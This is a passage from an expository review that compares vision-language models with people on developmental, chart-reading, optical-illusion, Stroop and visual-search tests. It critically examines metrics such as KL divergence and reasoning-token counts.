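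Within each task, the correlations across questions were mostly positive but small. Children found fractions and multiplication hard, while models had the most trouble counting objects in a picture. Children were relatively better than models at addition. In theory of mind, children found some types of question harder than others, but models did about equally well on all of them. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every maths question in the analysis right, so no correlation could be calculated for them in maths.

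The third level is the response distribution, the share of answers that go to each option. Tan and colleagues compared each model's distribution with those of children grouped by ability. In maths, sentence understanding and theory of mind, larger models were closer to higher-ability children, and the smallest models were closer to lower-ability children, who were often younger. In vocabulary and matrix puzzles, the match depended more on the model and usually varied little with the children's ability.

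All the models scored near chance on mental rotation. In preliminary tests on smaller models, no prompt reliably improved scores once the researchers corrected for a preference for one answer position. Three models with extra training in spatial reasoning scored 59%, but position preference alone could produce that score.

Newer models do better on at least one similar test. On the abstract figure-rotation puzzles of Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, 17 older models averaged 26%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55%, Claude Opus 5 77% and GPT-5.6 Sol 85%. People scored 93%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 35% when the puzzles used real-world objects. Some tests of this kind are harder for people, who answered only about 46% of the mental rotation questions in *Spatial-IQ* (2026) correctly.

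### How to read a Kullback–Leibler divergence

To measure how far a model's response distribution was from the children's, Tan and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If a share dᵢ of the children's answers and a share mᵢ of the model's answers go to option i, then

D(d ‖ m) = Σ dᵢ ln(dᵢ / mᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the options. The result is in units called nats. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the model puts less weight on options that children choose. If the model never chose an option that some children did, the formula would divide by zero, so the researchers added 10⁻¹² to every share.

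Suppose that 60% of children choose the correct first option, 20% choose the second, and 10% choose each of the other two. For a model that is always right, the first option contributes 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 1) = −0.3. The second contributes 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 10⁻¹²) = 5.2, and the last two contribute 2.5 each, for a total of about 10 nats. A model that chooses the four options 40%, 40%, 10% and 10% of the time scores 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.4), or about 0.1. The table adds four other models.

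| Model's answers (%) | Behaviour | Divergence from children (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0/100/0/0 | Always gives the children's favourite wrong answer | 21 |
| 100/0/0/0 | Always right | 10 |
| 25/25/25/25 | Guesses at random | 0.30 |
| 40/40/10/10 | Can't decide between the first two options | 0.10 |
| 60/10/10/20 | Right as often as children, with a different favourite wrong answer | 0.07 |
| 60/13/13/13 | Right as often as children, with no favourite wrong answer | 0.02 |

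A model that guesses without using the picture therefore scores far better than one that is always right. The large values also depend on the arbitrary constant. If the researchers had added 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻¹², the model that is always right would score 4.4 instead of 10 for the same answers. A high divergence on an easy question may only mean that the model is more reliable than children.

The low values in the table are also misleading, because a model can have low divergence while choosing different wrong answers from the children, as long as it is right about as often as they are. The divergence has two parts. The first compares how often children and the model are right. The second compares which wrong options they choose, multiplied by the share of children who are wrong. For the guessing model, the first part makes up 0.27 of the 0.30 nats. A model whose most common wrong answer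 differs from the children's can therefore score lower than the 40/40/10/10 model, whose most common wrong answer is the same as theirs.

This matters for the mental rotation task, where Tan and colleagues found fairly low divergences for all models and groups of children. If 65% of a group of children choose the right one of two shapes, a model that guesses at random has a divergence of about 0.05, so it would seem close to the children without having rotated anything.

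Ten answers per question are also few for estimating a distribution. Even a model whose true probabilities exactly matched the children's 60/20/10/10 would, by chance, leave out at least one of the four options in about 65% of sets of ten answers, and its divergence in those sets would be at least 2.4 nats. Tan and colleagues note that more precise estimates would take many more runs.

### Like a young child, or only as uncertain?

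These properties may explain why small models match lower-ability children on some tasks. Both are often unsure of the answer, so they spread their choices over several options. When a question is too hard for a group of children, their answers may split almost evenly across the four options, and a model that can't interpret the picture at all will match that split almost perfectly.

The children's distribution also describes a group, whereas the model's describes repeated answers from a single system. When 20% of children choose the same wrong option, each of them may firmly believe it and choose it again the next day. A model that chooses that option in 20% of runs changes its answer from one run to the next, so it resembles the group's average but perhaps no individual child. To compare the model with individual children, researchers would have to ask the same children the same question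 several times.

An earlier study by the same research group reduced the problem of overconfident models. In *DevBench*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2024) converted each model's scores for how well the pictures matched a word or sentence into probabilities, instead of sampling answers. They then made all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme using a single setting, chosen to fit the human data as closely as possible. On a vocabulary test, weaker models were more similar to younger children, and stronger models to older children and adults. One model, OpenCLIP, went through the same sequence during training.

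*DevBench* also gives baselines for judging how far a model diverges from people. On the vocabulary test, the divergence was 0.09 between two random halves of the human participants, 0.18 between people and the closest model, and 0.74 between people and an untrained network. On a grammar test, the corresponding values were 0.03, 0.58 and 0.91, so even the closest model's score was nearer to the untrained network's than to the human baseline.

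The adjustment removes differences in overall confidence, but a model that only sometimes finds the right picture will still fit children who only sometimes find it. The age trend was also missing from the vocabulary task in *LEVANTE-bench*, which used different models and sampled their answers. The vocabulary result may therefore depend on the models or the method.

A better test of whether solvers share mistakes is to compare only their wrong answers. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, did this for language models, without images, using 3,202 four-option exam questions. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, made 1,781 errors and chose the students' most common wrong answer in 52% of them. A model with 72 billion parameters made 435 errors and chose that answer in 59%. Choosing randomly among the wrong options would give 33%.

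These models resembled students in more than their uncertainty, but the similarity wasn't limited to small models. It also depended on the format. When the models scored the text of each option without seeing the others, they chose the students' most common wrong answer only 39% to 44% of the time. Even the higher figures don't show that a model reasoned as the students did, because the most common wrong answer may be the one that looks most like the right one.

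The most informative questions to ask VLMs would be like the one about the orange, where young children favour a particular wrong answer and older children don't. If small models favoured the same wrong answers as young children on many such questions, and equally inaccurate models with different training did not, uncertainty alone couldn't explain the match.

### Reading charts

Charts offer another way to compare errors, because psychologists and visualization researchers have already tested many people on them. In *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models*, Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) combined six tests, for a total of 851 questions, on tasks such as reading a value from a bar graph or judging a trend. They gave eight models, including GPT-4V and several small open ones, each question ten times.

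For each question, they calculated the share of people who answered correctly and the share of each model's answers that were correct, then correlated the two across each test. This measures whether the same questions are hard for people and models, but not whether they give the same wrong answers. Unlike κ, a correlation can be high even if one solver is much more accurate overall.

To find the highest correlation a model could be expected to reach, the researchers randomly split the people into two halves and correlated the halves. They corrected for the smaller size of each half, which raises a correlation of 0.80, for example, to 0.89. The table gives the closest model on each test, counting only answers in a valid format.

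| Test | Questions | Closest model | Correlation with people | Split-half ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGR | 13 | GPT-4V | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| VLAT | 53 | LLaVA1.5-Vicuna-13B | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| CALVI | 60 | Pix2Struct-0.3B | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| HOLF | 384 | LLaVA1.6-Yi-34B | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| HOLF-Multi | 216 | GPT-4V | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| ChartQA-Human | 125 | GPT-4V | 0.43 | 0.89 |

The format requirement had a large effect on some models. Only 32% of LLaVA1.6-Yi-34B's answers were valid, so it may have reached 0.42 on HOLF because the questions it answered validly were ones that suited it. When Verma and colleagues counted invalid answers as wrong, GPT-4V was closest to people on all six tests, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.55.

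All of these models were well below the ceiling, but many individual people might be too. The ceiling comes from comparing averages over large groups, in which individual quirks cancel out. If a test's questions ranged evenly from ones that nobody gets right to ones that everybody does, a typical person's pattern of right and wrong answers would correlate with the group average at only about 0.58. The models' error patterns differed from the average person's, but the ceiling doesn't establish whether they fell outside the range of individuals.

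The models in this study are now old. Verma and colleagues note that newer models, such as Claude Fable and GPT-5.6, solve many complex chart problems, but that it is still unclear whether they solve them the way people do.

Duan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do MLLMs See What We See?*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-VL the VLAT questions with new data in the charts, and asked for a short explanation with each answer. They sorted 309 wrong answers into types, starting from a scheme that co-author Carolina Nobre had earlier developed with other colleagues from people's errors. Some were errors people also make, such as misreading a value or misunderstanding the question. The researchers classed others as specific to machines, including explanations that contradict the answer and answers that change with the order of the options. In a pilot with 20 questions, Claude Sonnet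 4's accuracy ranged from 67% to 79% depending on that order.

In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 had to count the Asian countries with slower internet than South Korea. It estimated South Korea's speed at 14.5 megabits per second and listed ten countries as slower, including China and Vietnam at 16.8. Without those two, the list would have had eight countries, the right answer, but the model answered 11. Its explanation suggests that it went wrong in comparing and counting the values, but such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer. Duan and colleagues also relied on what the models wrote, including the points in the image where they reported looking, to infer one of the error types, "attention misalignment".

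People and models can also be equally accurate but make errors for different reasons. Of the 60 charts in CALVI, 45 are misleading by design, for instance because the scale has an unsuitable range or runs in an unusual direction. The small model Pix2Struct-0.3B scored only one percentage point below people on the misleading charts for which it gave valid answers, but 42 points below them on the ordinary charts. The misleading designs probably fooled many people who could read ordinary charts, whereas the model had trouble with both kinds.

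## Optical illusions, altered familiar images and conflict tasks

Optical illusions are useful for comparing models with people because researchers know in advance which mistake people will make. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines have the same length, but one ends in ordinary arrowheads and the other in fins that open outwards. Most people see the line with the open fins as longer, even after measuring both. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two identical circles appear to differ in size because small circles surround one and large circles surround the other.

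If a VLM picks the same line as people when asked which is longer, its visual processing may represent that line as longer, or it may have recognised a famous illusion and repeated what psychology texts report about it. Recall can also lead it to answer that the lines are equal, since the same texts explain that they are.

Suppose the line with open fins is at the top, and the question is which line looks longer. The table shows the answers of four imaginary solvers to this figure and three variants.

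| Solver | Standard figure | Fins swapped | No fins | Bottom line much longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the illusion as people do | Top | Bottom | Same | Bottom |
| Compares the lengths accurately | Same | Same | Same | Bottom |
| Recalls that the lines are equal | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Recalls that the line with open fins looks longer | Top | Bottom | Same | Top |

On the standard figure, a solver that relies on recall can give either the answer people give or the measured one. Its reliance on recall becomes clear when the bottom line really is much longer, because it then gets wrong a difference that people see at once.

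### Illusions that aren't illusions

*The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) introduced many researchers to this control. It tested eight models on ten well-known illusions, an altered version of each that contained no illusion, and some simple control pictures. The altered Müller-Lyer figure had lines of very different lengths, and the altered duck-rabbit was an ordinary duck. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini treated most of the altered pictures as illusions, and nearly all of them when the prompt began with "In the following visual illusion". They also reported illusions in some of the control pictures. The study was small, with one altered picture per illusion and no human participants.

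Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, tested 52 people as well as models, asking separately how each figure appeared and how it really was. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 75% of the genuine illusions, compared with 62.5% for people. On altered versions of the illusions it had got right, GPT-4o answered both correctly only 14% of the time, while Claude 3.5 never did and people always did. The models' good results on genuine illusions were therefore poor evidence that they had compared the shapes.

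Later models made the same error. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 27 illusions. They gave a model credit only if it answered correctly both when asked whether two things were the same and when asked whether they were different. GPT-5 scored 92% on the original illusions and 4% on versions altered so that the correct answer changed.

Sun and colleagues also removed the elements that cause the illusion, such as the fins. On these plainer pictures, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 97% to 52% when the answer changed. The drop was about half as large as with the illusions, so they conclude that memory overrides what GPT-5 sees. Recall probably explains the additional loss on the illusions. But GPT-5 also got almost half of the altered pictures wrong when there was no famous illusion to recognise, so it had some other difficulty too.

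The paper attributes other models' errors to different causes, such as weak visual processing in the Qwen models. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 46% on the original illusions and 51% on the altered ones, which the paper interprets as a sign that the model relied more on the picture. However, a model that guessed but kept its two answers consistent would also score about 50% on both.

When the prompt told GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully, its accuracy on altered size illusions rose by 64 percentage points, but its accuracy on the originals fell by 84 points because it now judged equal sizes to be different. It may have started to respond to the illusion as people do, or it may just have switched to answering "different". To find out, researchers would have to ask the model which item looks larger and then swap the elements that cause the illusion.

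### Answers that follow the picture

Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, made this swap. The study used 300 new drawings of 25 illusions and two recent models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Thirteen of the illusions require a choice between two sides, and for these Watanabe calculated

D = answers naming the side people would choose / all answers naming a side.

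A model that always answers "top" has a D of 0.5, because the swap moves the illusion to the other side. With reasoning on, Sonnet's D averaged 0.81 when it was asked only which side looked larger, longer or lighter. Its D was 1.00 for the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus illusions, and it correctly answered "same" when the fins or surrounding circles were absent. Its average D was 0.85 even when the prompt stated the true answer. Haiku without reasoning was close to chance, at 0.54.

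Sonnet's answers therefore depended on the picture for many but not all illusions. Its D was 0.50 for the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer. Some answers clearly came from recognizing the figure. The Kanizsa figure has three notched discs, arranged so that people see a triangle between them. When Watanabe turned the notches outwards, which removes the triangle, the models still reported one in 90% to 100% of their answers. They also reported movement in two patterns from which Watanabe had removed the cause of the apparent motion.

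The swap rules out a fixed answer, but not the rule in the last row of the table above. Sonnet could have identified the line with open fins and answered from what it had learned in training, that people see such lines as longer. To rule this out, Watanabe would have needed figures with both fins and unequal lines, but only the figures without fins had lines that differed in length. Without such figures, it is also unclear why Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time when asked which line was actually longer. It may have compared the lines accurately, or relied on having learned that they are equal. Watanabe acknowledges that the models may have learned how people describe these figures.

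A more demanding test would gradually lengthen the line that looks shorter until the model called the two equal. For people, that point depends on details such as the angle of the fins. If the model's point shifted in the same way, the model would probably not be relying on a remembered rule about which line looks longer.

Networks that learn from images and don't answer questions in words provide stronger evidence for a visual cause. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) reviews several examples. Filters adapted to the statistics of natural images reproduce simple brightness illusions, and networks that learn to reconstruct images from edges reproduce illusions in which a colour seems to fill a surface. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) found parts of image-denoising networks that respond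 to illusions. Switching those parts off changed how the networks represented the pictures.

One possible reason is that any system that learns to represent natural scenes efficiently acquires some of the same biases. These results make it plausible that a VLM's image encoder contributes to some illusion-like answers, but they don't show that it caused Sonnet's.

### Five-legged dogs

Familiar objects allow a similar test, because a model can correctly answer how many legs a dog has without using the picture. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used image generators to add a leg to 91 animals, giving birds three legs and mammals five. They also altered logos, flags, chess boards and other things, and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The five models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, got every question about the unaltered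 pictures right, but their average accuracy on the altered animals was 2.1%.

Two later studies found the same kind of error in newer models. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested GPT-5, among others. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures. The last column of the table shows how often models shown an altered picture gave the answer that would be right for a normal one.

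| Study | Solver | Correct on normal pictures | Correct on altered pictures | Usual answer on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues, all seven topics | Average of five models | 100% | 17.1% | 75.7% |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There*, counting | GPT-5 | 93.2% | 15.1% | 84.5% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% | 39.1% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | People | 98.9% | 97.5% | Not reported |

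The pictures differ between studies, so the higher average in the third row doesn't necessarily mean that models have improved. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy of the 16 models on normal pictures (96.9%) but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. Alzahrani and colleagues switched reasoning off for this comparison. When they switched it on for four open models, accuracy on altered pictures rose by only 3.8 percentage points on average.

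The human scores are based on the majority vote of 25 people per picture, so a typical individual probably scored lower. In Vo and colleagues' study, people under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%. Even so, people who have time to look do not often give the usual number for an altered object.

The models might fail because they can't detect the extra leg, because they can't count, or because they rely more on what they learned about dogs than on the picture. If the only problem were counting, their errors should be spread over several numbers, but 77% of the errors in *CounterCount* were the usual number. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' image encoders, and it identified the number of legs with 95% accuracy. So the encoders had kept the information, at least in a form that a classifier could use.

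Other experiments suggest that recognising the object triggers the error:

- Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models didn't need the name.
- Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised average accuracy by 4.3 points.
- Removing the background raised accuracy from 17% to 38% in the study by Vo and colleagues.
- Increasing the weight that open models gave to the relevant visual tokens raised accuracy by 3.3 points.

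All these effects are in the direction that recall predicts, but most are small compared with the gap between normal and altered pictures. Recall is the best-supported explanation for why errors concentrate on one number, though other weaknesses probably contribute.

The models may have learned the facts they recall from images rather than text. Nearly all the dogs in their training pictures, for example, have four legs. Text seems to play some part, since accuracy fell by two to six points when Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name on the altered picture.

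To exclude outside knowledge, one of their tests used newly drawn grids that no training text describes. The number of shapes per cell followed a regular pattern except in one cell, and the test asked about that cell. The models were right 22% of the time, and 56% of their errors matched the surrounding pattern. Regularities in the image itself can therefore also lead a model to a wrong answer.

Training on similar examples helps, but mainly with the kind of object used in training. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), two Qwen2.5-VL models initially got none of the altered animals right. After training on simple drawings of animals with different numbers of legs, they scored between 22% and 35%. Their gains on other altered objects were smaller and less consistent.

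### When a word interferes with a colour

In a conflict task, one feature of the display interferes with the response to another. The best known is the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in green. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that people in the original experiment took 110.3 seconds to name the colours of 100 such words, compared with 63.3 seconds for plain squares. The ink colour did not affect how fast they read the words. In flanker tasks, people identify a letter or number in the middle of a row and ignore its neighbours.

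A trial is congruent if the two features call for the same response and incongruent if they call for different ones. The congruency effect is the difference in performance between congruent and incongruent trials. People mainly respond more slowly on incongruent trials, whereas studies of models usually compare accuracy.

In *Machine Psychophysics*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 108 VLMs a Stroop task, two flanker tasks, and harder "squared" versions in which the answer options contain a further conflict. The tasks had 2,220 trials in total. The models were significantly more accurate on congruent trials in all three standard tasks. Luo and colleagues conclude that a limited form of human-like executive function may have emerged.

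Members of the same group developed this argument in a longer study, *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tested 47 models on 4,410 tasks, some with realistic pictures. Average accuracy fell from 85% on congruent trials to 57% on incongruent ones, and from 63% to 30% in the squared versions. The study likens a model's size to the time a person has to respond. People who must answer within about 200 milliseconds can only guess. With slightly more time, the distracting feature starts to influence them, so they fall below chance on incongruent trials. With more time still, they recover. On the squared tasks, small models guessed and larger ones fell below chance.

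This similarity is weaker than it looks. The human curve shows how people do with more time, whereas the model curve compares separately trained models. Below-chance accuracy shows that the distracting feature influenced the answer, but a model that misunderstood which feature to report would also score below chance. Even the largest models didn't recover fully on the squared tasks, whereas people eventually do.

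The effect is also larger in models than in people. *CogBattery* (2026) compared people with language models on a text-only Stroop task. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 92.5% in people and from 92.6% to 55.5% in models. On incongruent trials, models answered with the distracting word 38% of the time, compared with 4% for people, although the difference was smaller for the largest models.

In people, a conflicting word disrupts colour naming, but a conflicting colour hardly disrupts reading. Wang and colleagues found that 37 of 43 models were about equally accurate at both tasks on the same pictures.

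Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, looked for the cause of the interference in CLIP, which matches pictures to captions and has no language model that could recall facts about the Stroop task. On incongruent pictures, CLIP chose the right caption 98% of the time for the word, but about 20% of the time for the ink colour. When the researchers scrambled the letters but kept the font, size and colour, about 78% of its choices matched the ink. So the interference came from a readable colour word, not just from the presence of letters.

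Teker and colleagues also found that the word influenced the vectors from CLIP's image encoder more than the ink color did, so in this case the human-like error begins in visual processing. Human development offers a parallel, since children who can't yet read show little interference. But unlike children learning to read, CLIP learned from captions, which may often repeat the words visible in a picture.

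In VLMs that generate text, the result depends heavily on the instructions. Qwen2-VL-7B named the right ink colour on 31% of incongruent pictures when instructed to ignore the written word, and on 60% with a shorter prompt that didn't mention the word's meaning. With other wordings, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%. A congruency effect in a VLM may therefore partly reflect how the model interprets the instructions.

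The same problem arises with conflict adaptation, a subtler human effect in which people do better on an incongruent trial if the previous one was also incongruent. Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, showed 13 models pictures of two coloured words and asked for both ink colours. Twelve of them assigned a higher probability to the correct colour of an incongruent second word if the first word was also incongruent. Hu then switched off a group of internal features in InternVL3.5-4B. Its error rate on incongruent second words rose from 17.5% to 59.2% after a congruent word and from 2.5% to 20.8% after an incongruent one, while its error rate on congruent trials hardly changed.

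This causal intervention shows that the features help the model answer correctly when word and ink conflict. They may resolve the conflict or keep track of the instructions. Hu notes that an incongruent first word may just make the task clearer. With the features switched off, the model sometimes answered "ink" instead of naming a colour.

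## Searching a crowded display

In a crowded display, many objects share the same few features, which makes it hard to keep track of which feature belongs to which object. The difficulty in a Stroop picture is different, because two features of the same word compete for the answer. Psychologists study crowded displays with visual search, in which a person looks for one item (the target) among others (the distractors) and reports whether it is there.

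### Feature search and conjunction search

People looking for a green T among red distractor Ts find it about as quickly whether the display has five items or 30. This is called feature search, because a single feature, colour, distinguishes the target. If the distractors are green Ls and red Ts, neither colour nor shape alone is enough, and people have to find the combination. This is called conjunction search, and it takes longer with each additional item.

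Researchers summarise such results as a slope, the extra time per item. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, used a public set of 75,910 human trials, and people answered correctly in about 98% of them. In conjunction search, their response times rose by 9.2 milliseconds per item when the target was present and by 25.7 when it was absent.

Checking items one by one would produce a steeper slope when the target is absent. If each check takes t milliseconds and there are n items, ruling out the target takes nt milliseconds. Someone who stops on finding the target needs (n + 1)/2 checks on average, so the slope is t/2 when the target is present and t when it is absent. The measured ratio of the slopes is 2.8, so this account correctly predicts which slope is steeper but underestimates the ratio, which it puts at 2. As with Sternberg's digits, a parallel process with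 limited capacity could also explain the rising times.

### How features end up on the wrong object

Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade proposed the best-known explanation, feature integration theory, in 1980. According to the theory, the visual system registers simple features such as colour and orientation automatically and across the whole scene at once. Binding these features into objects takes attention, which people direct to one place at a time. People can spot a unique colour without binding, so adding distractors hardly slows them down. But to find a green T among green Ls and red Ts, they have to bind colour to shape, so the search takes longer as the number of distractors grows.

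The theory predicts that people who can't attend to each object will sometimes combine features wrongly. Treisman and Hilary Schmidt confirmed this in 1982 by showing people coloured shapes for about 200 milliseconds. Some reported objects that weren't there, such as a green triangle when the green shape had been a circle. Psychologists call these errors illusory conjunctions.

But people don't have to check every item. They move their eyes only three or four times a second, so at 25.7 milliseconds per item they can't look at each one in turn. In Guided Search, a later theory by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, features such as colour direct attention to likely targets, so someone looking for a green T can ignore everything red.

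### The binding account of model errors

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) argued in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* that VLMs fail on crowded pictures for the same reason people do when they get only a brief look. They tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, and much stronger models have been released since.

In feature search, all four models were right every time, with up to 50 distractors. In conjunction search, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects, and accuracy fell substantially as the number grew. The models counted up to about five objects accurately but did much worse with six or more. People can also judge the number of objects at a glance only up to about four to six.

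Campbell and colleagues also asked the models to list all the objects in a scene, and varied how easily the objects' features could be mixed up. They measured this by counting "feature triplets", sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, which could lead a model to report a yellow X. The models made more errors in scenes with more triplets.

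Campbell and colleagues attribute the errors to how the models represent objects. If a system uses the same internal representation of "green" for every green object, what it learns about green triangles can help it with green stars. But when it processes several objects at once, their features can interfere. People avoid this by attending to objects one at a time, but the models have no such mechanism. A system with a separate representation for every combination of colour and shape wouldn't mix up features, so the errors suggest that the models represent colour and shape separately.

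The triplet result supports this account best, because it links errors to a specific risk of confusion. However, the error score also counted objects that the model left out, so the result doesn't show that most errors were illusory conjunctions. The counting results are harder to explain this way, because the models did worst when all the objects had the same colour and shape, and swapping features between identical objects changes nothing. Those errors must come from failing to tell the objects apart, perhaps because the models didn't bind each object to its location.

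The analogy task gives mixed support for the binding explanation. The models saw a pair of objects and chose which of two other pairs had the same relations, such as same shape but different colours. Showing each pair as a separate image, which should reduce interference, raised GPT-4V's accuracy from 91% to 99%. Gemini Ultra 1.5 improved only from 56% to 60%, with 50% expected from guessing. It correctly named all the shapes and colours even when the three pairs were in a single image, so binding errors can't explain why it failed.

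The comparison with brief exposure is also loose. Campbell and colleagues collected no human data on search, and their prompts told the models to describe each shape before answering, which a person who sees a display for a fraction of a second cannot do.

*I Spy With My Model's Eye* (Burden, Prunty and colleagues, 2025) made a closer comparison by limiting how long 90 people saw each display, for example to 1.5 seconds. People and models had to report which quarter of the picture contained the target. When the target was a much larger circle than the distractors, GPT-4o averaged 83% accuracy, and adding distractors didn't lower it. When the target was only slightly larger, GPT-4o averaged 43% and did worse with more distractors. People showed the same pattern.

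GPT-4o also had trouble finding a 2 among 5s of the same colour, but training on 100 examples improved its accuracy substantially. The improvement extended to displays with more distractors than any in the training set, and to finding a T among Ls, but not to targets that required combining shape with colour. So part of GPT-4o's difficulty came from a lack of practice with these shapes, although its performance still depended on the number of items after training.

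### Searching only the yellow items

Models and people may struggle with the same displays because of the displays themselves. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, showed the same pictures to 1,250 people and three lightweight Google models, which answered without reasoning tokens. The target was a plain yellow square, or a cube in the 3D version, among up to 255 other items. Across 18 types of display, the models' error rates rose with people's response times (rank correlation 0.91).

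But two of the displays distinguished between the solvers' strategies. One mixed yellow circles with blue squares, and the other also included blue circles. Both had the same total number of items, so the one with blue circles had fewer yellow items. With 128 items including the target, 65 were yellow in the display without blue circles and 43 in the display with them.

Someone who searches only the yellow items should therefore find the second display easier. People did, but the models made more errors on it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people probably filtered out the blue items and then checked the shapes of the rest. The models, which had to answer directly, couldn't filter the display and then look again.

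People and models also differed when the target was missing. People were more accurate on these trials than when it was present, and usually took longer. The models often defaulted to one answer, which depended on the display. In the largest displays of yellow circles and blue squares, they missed at most 9% of targets but reported a target in more than half of the displays without one. In the hardest 3D search, which included textured yellow cubes, they missed up to 79% of targets but were almost always right when there was none.

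These findings may not apply to models that can reason before answering, but they illustrate how a high correlation in difficulty can hide a difference in strategy. The correlation stayed high because the two displays that revealed the difference were only a small part of the comparison.

### Reasoning tokens in place of response times

Wick used the number of reasoning tokens as a stand-in for response time. The models looked for a red T among black Ts (feature search) or among red Ls and black Ts (conjunction search), in displays of 4, 8, 16 or 32 items.

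All the models were perfect at feature search. In conjunction displays with 32 items, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were right 98% of the time, so the sharp decline in accuracy that Campbell and colleagues found in 2024 had largely disappeared in the best models. The older GPT-4o scored 50%. Since the models almost never reported a target that wasn't there, GPT-4o must have missed nearly every target.

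Like people's response times, token use hardly changed with the number of items in feature search but rose in conjunction search. When the target was present, the increase was clearest for GPT-5.5 (4.98 tokens per item) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning on (2.76). Blurring the letters slightly didn't make GPT-5.5 use more tokens, so the increase probably wasn't caused by difficulty making out small letters.

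The main mismatch in Wick is that people's slopes are steeper when the target is absent, whereas the models' slopes in conjunction search were steeper when it was present. Wick also tested a search for a black T among black Ls, where colour does not help. The table gives the slopes.

| Search | Solver | Target present, per item | Target absent, per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | People | 9.2 ms | 25.7 ms |
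| Conjunction | GPT-5.5 | 4.98 tokens | 2.94 tokens |
| Conjunction | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 tokens | 0.07 tokens |
| T among Ls | GPT-5.5 | 3.8 tokens | 12.5 tokens |

Wick concludes that the models reverse the human order, but the last row shows that this depends on the display. When the letters were all black, GPT-5.5 used many more tokens per item to rule a target out than to find one, as a thorough search would require. Wick suggests that the reversal may occur because the models spend tokens confirming and locating a target they have already found, which they could do whether or not they search item by item.

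Another task was to count the Ts among Ls, with one to four Ts in each display. Claude Opus 4.8 was right 96.7% of the time and GPT-5.5 99.3%, though GPT-5.5 used more than a thousand tokens per trial on the most crowded displays. Wick presents this as a departure from human behaviour, because people who have found one target often miss others. But the study collected no human counts, and people with unlimited time might have done just as well. The result also doesn't show that the models can count more than four targets, since no display had more.

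People easily spot a tilted bar among vertical ones, so they should also find it easy to confirm that no bar is tilted. Confirming this was the hardest case for both models. GPT-5.5 was always right but used a median of 241 tokens, compared with 69 when it had to rule out a vertical bar among tilted ones. Claude Opus 4.8 was right on 51 of 100 trials, compared with 96 when it had to rule out a vertical bar. Wick notes that the wording may have contributed to the difference, since one question said "tilted" and the other "vertical".

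### What a token count can measure

Claude Opus 4.8 sets its own amount of reasoning, and it reasoned very little in most of these tasks. It used three or four tokens per trial to look for a T among Ls and was always right. It also barely reasoned when ruling out a tilted bar, but its accuracy there was at chance. So a low token count can mean either that a task was easy or that the model reasoned too little about a hard one.

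A model may produce many reasoning tokens without needing them all. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 90% of the 50 conjunction displays with 32 items when reasoning was off and 98% when it was on, a difference of four displays. So it could usually answer correctly without the reasoning text, whose length is supposed to measure its search.

The evidence for token counts is better outside vision. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which de Varda and colleagues compared people's response times with the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on seven tasks. The correlation averaged 0.57 across problems within a task and was 0.97 across tasks. Critics replied that models also write long texts about trivial sums, that the text may not reflect the underlying computation, and that similar behaviour doesn't imply a similar algorithm. De Varda and colleagues defended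 the correlation but did not claim it showed a shared algorithm.

Hu and Wang then tested whether the match depends on a setting that is meant to control how much two open models reason. The match was nearly the same at all three levels, but in most tasks the setting had little effect on the number of tokens. They acknowledge in their methods that a stable match means little if the setting doesn't change the length of the reasoning.

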